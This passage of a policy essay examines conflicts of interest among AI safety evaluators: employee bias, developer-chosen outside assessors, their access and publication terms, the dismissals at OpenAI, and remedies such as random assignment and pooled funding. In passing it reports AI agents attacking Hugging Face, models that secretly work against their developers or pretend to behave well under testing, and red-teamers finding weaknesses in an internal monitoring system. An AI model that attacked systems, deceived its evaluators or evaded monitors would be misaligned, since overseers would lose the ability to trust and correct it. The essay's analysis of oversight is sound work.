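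These are statements about a company and its circumstances, and an employee can agree with them while believing, as forensic evaluators tend to, that she is less biased than her colleagues. A developer could check whether its staff believe this about themselves by asking each of them how much commercial pressure affects their own assessments and those of their colleagues. It could also use Moore and colleagues' method, giving two groups of evaluators the same test results but telling one group that the model was their employer's and the other that it was a competitor's. If employees judged their own company's model more leniently, that would be much better evidence of bias than anything in the public record.

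### Where the comparison fails

AI developers have a reason to be careful that most of the other professionals lacked, because they may be among the victims if they release a catastrophically dangerous model. An auditor who approves false accounts seldom loses her own savings when the company collapses. The developers' reason may be weaker than it sounds, because the danger is uncertain and shared with everyone, while the employee personally receives the shares and the promotion soon. The securitisation managers whom Cheng and colleagues studied also shared the danger they helped to create, but on average this did not make them cautious about their own homes.

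Even a developer that cares only about money also has a reason to avoid accidents. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident disrupted OpenAI's training and led the company to hold back a product. But this incentive is strongest for harm that people would notice quickly and trace to the developer. It is weaker for harm that appears years later or that several companies' models cause together, and if the harm were severe enough, there would be no company left to punish.

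Many people took jobs at AI companies because they were worried about AI. Selection may therefore put unusually cautious people in charge of safety, whereas rating agencies and fund sellers probably attracted people who already thought well of bonds or funds. The influence of these cautious employees depends on whether they stay and whether anyone listens to them. Employees who lose confidence in a company's safety work are more likely to leave, so those who remain will on average trust it more. Someone who joined to make AI safer may also find it particularly hard to conclude that her employer is making it more dangerous, since that would call her career into question.

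Warning of danger can benefit an AI company, whereas an auditor gains little by reporting alarming problems in a client's accounts. A developer that describes its next model as powerful enough to be dangerous is also advertising it to customers and investors. Such warnings could also lead to strict rules, which might be easier for a large company to follow than for a small competitor. These incentives could be leading Anthropic to exaggerate when it predicts that its models will soon be able to replace researchers.

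The direction of the bias probably depends on what the company is judging. A general warning about future models does the company little harm and may attract attention, but a finding that the model it is about to sell is too dangerous to release costs it money immediately. By August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests to measure, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Judgments like this are the most exposed to a conflict of interest, because they concern models already in use and no remaining test could easily prove them wrong.

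## Outside assessors of AI developers: who chooses, pays and edits them

An outside assessor usually has no shares in the developer and no manager there to please, so she can interpret a doubtful test result without an employee's stake in the answer. But the arrangement may give her a different stake. A developer that chose her can choose someone else next time. If it pays her, she can lose the fee, and if she needs its permission to examine its models, an unwelcome report could end her access. The developer may also have the right to edit what she publishes.

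In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. By mid-November the two companies had announced work with six outside organisations. Each developer chose its own assessors, which worries some experts, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The arrangements differ in who pays, what other business the developer and assessor do together, how much time and access the assessor gets, and who controls publication.

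### Accenture, a paid assessor with other business

On September 18, Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing Anthropic's safeguards and trying to make its models misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

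Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term, but that it was paying now because the work was important and urgent. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed pooled or state funding in June. No such fund existed in September, so the realistic alternative was an assessor with its own money or no assessor.

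Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group built around Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, their colleagues might have more trouble selling it. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both developers makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a wider interest in businesses trusting AI. Accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited had much the same conflict of interest, and studies disagree about whether it made them more lenient.

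On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, they said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture probably fails the condition on other business because it has a practice with 30,000 trained staff, although that practice could be insignificant to a company of its size.

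The letter's condition on payment would still let a developer pay its assessor a flat fee, which did not keep Moore and colleagues' agents impartial. The developer could also drop the assessor after a critical report.

### METR, an assessor with its own money

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems in October. Their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details when a question really depends on them. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

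METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. Even an assessor funded by donations could lose access to a developer's models, and METR has said that its need for access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers.

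METR's critics are more concerned about its social ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but friendships and shared beliefs can also influence an assessor. They could make METR lenient towards a company where it knows many people, or strict, since many people in its field worry about the dangers of AI.

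METR has gained more control over what it publishes. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR reports that Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, although the review found the company's main evidence inadequate. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because an assessor may soften a draft to avoid it. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

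The terms were tighter when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post about the test that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. A legal team might reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team's job is to protect the company's image.

Few assessors have METR's freedom even at Anthropic, which sorts them into three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, which adds access close to an employee's. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Newer partners generally start with less access and weaker publication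 rights while Anthropic checks that they can do the work and keep secrets.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison works well for access but poorly for selection, because regulators choose the banks' examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

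### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
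- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings to help monitor and correct their training.

OpenAI says it is giving assessors "deep access" and letting them use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR can set its own priorities within its assigned training run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, and a second METR assessment still depended on agreement about what it would cover.

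Altman had promised "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who doubts her manager's judgment might well stay silent under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

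Apollo's terms give it more freedom to publish. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo can report the refusal.

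Goodfire is closer to a supplier. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If so, Goodfire turned down that money to stay independent, although it is still awkward for it to criticise a possible buyer.

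| | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | METR takes no payment for evaluations |
| Other business or benefits | Joint business group selling services built on Claude | Free access to models | Free access for METR; a reported takeover approach to Goodfire |
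| Time and access | Early stage, with less access than METR | Six people, with access close to an employee's | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce, with selected material |
| Publication | More restricted than METR's | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions for Apollo; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Apollo could therefore do excellent work on deceptive models and still not learn whether OpenAI's managers had ignored a warning about one.

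### How time affects what an assessor finds

SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, although the standard it uses says that 20 are often necessary. A shorter test doesn't make an assessor biased, but it helps the developer, because she has less time to find problems. Suppose that she has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw on each day she works. Then

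chance of finding it in 4 days = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

chance of finding it in 20 days = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The numbers are invented, and real testers get better at finding flaws as they learn how a model behaves. But if readers find "we found no serious problem" equally reassuring after either test, the developer benefits from allowing less time.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a similar shortage. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days at OpenAI, and further visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Even so, they gave the public a far better account of the attack than it would otherwise have had.

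An assessor that the developer doesn't pay can also have too little access. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly check whether the final version's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but those testers worked in a campaign that OpenAI ran.

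METR and SecureBio deserve credit for disclosing such limits, but readers must then judge how far to discount a report, and people did this badly in the disclosure experiments. AVERI, an auditing organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has proposed a scale that might help. Its framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If assessors used the same scale, readers could at least tell a few days of testing from a thorough audit.

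### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

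Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies doing. The three fired employees allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also claims their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside assessors. Five weeks later it signed the agreements with METR and the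 others, so Balesni's fear that it would use the dismissals to cut METR off has not come true.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right, but other employees will decide what to tell assessors based on what they think happened. Even a justified dismissal can frighten them if they don't know which conversation broke the rules. Wang and her colleagues warned of this effect. A precise written rule about what staff may share would reduce it. Anthropic's rule is that, except for excluded categories of information, employees can share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

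### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons to restrict what an assessor can see and publish. Details of how a company trained a model could help competitors, and an account of a weak safeguard could help someone trying to get past it. Assessors can also suffer security failures. METR reported two incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using publicly available models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

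To explain a risk, an assessor may need information that the company considers a trade secret. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what assessors published, partly to protect such information, before Anthropic became more flexible. Apollo's right to describe how a redaction affects its conclusions is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if readers believe Apollo would use it.

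Some technical methods can protect secrets without giving anyone editorial control. MINT Research describes a confidential test of biological knowledge that used secure computation, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts also stops a developer from preparing its model for them. This method suits a fixed set of questions much better than an inquiry into how managers made a decision.

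The developers' other argument for choosing their own assessors is that the work requires expertise. An assessor has to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to behave well, and few people can do this. Anthropic lists this ability among its four conditions for assessors, along with independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. A developer knows its own systems best, so it may be well placed to judge who understands them, but the same knowledge would help it find an assessor who is likely to miss something. An independent body could check assessors' skills and security instead, as licensing bodies do in other professions.

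### Four possible remedies

Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient assessor. Suppose that five equally skilled assessors each have a 50 percent chance of approving a borderline model. If an outside body picks one at random, the chance of approval is 50 percent. If the developer can tell from their past work who would approve, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

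None of the assessors has to change her mind. With only two assessors, the developer's chance falls to 75 percent, so a shortage of experts would limit what it could gain by choosing. But random assignment would also help less in that case, and both assessors would still have to be capable of the work.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the assessors. An assessor could then upset one company without losing her income, provided the companies did not control the fund. METR and the AI Security Institute already have independent funding but still need developers' cooperation, so a fund would probably work better if assessors also had a right of access.

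In a re-check, a second assessor would repeat some of the first one's work. Test scores are simple to re-check because she can run the same test on the same saved version of the model. Attacks on safeguards are also easy to verify. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new weaknesses. A company that doubts such a finding can try the attack itself. A judgment that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" is much harder to re-check, though METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey suggests a second reader can still find mistakes in the argument.

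The second assessor should probably do more than read the developer's case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check how a developer reached its conclusions from those that apply independent methods. Checking takes less work, but it may make an assessor more lenient, as with auditors who only accept or reject a client's figure.

In Gujarat, a package of reforms for pollution auditors that included random assignment, central payment and re-checks worked. No experiment seems to have tested any of these measures on assessors of AI developers, among whom honest misjudgment may be a larger problem than invented results.

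Illinois, California and the EU have used legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same year, goes further. Developers that sign it agree to let independent evaluators test models that could pose the most serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while experts are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow.

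There is some evidence from other professions that legal duties can help. A duty to put clients first seems to have improved the retirement products that American brokers sold. But requiring an audit by law does not by itself make the audit honest, as the legally required audits of Enron and Gujarat's factories showed.
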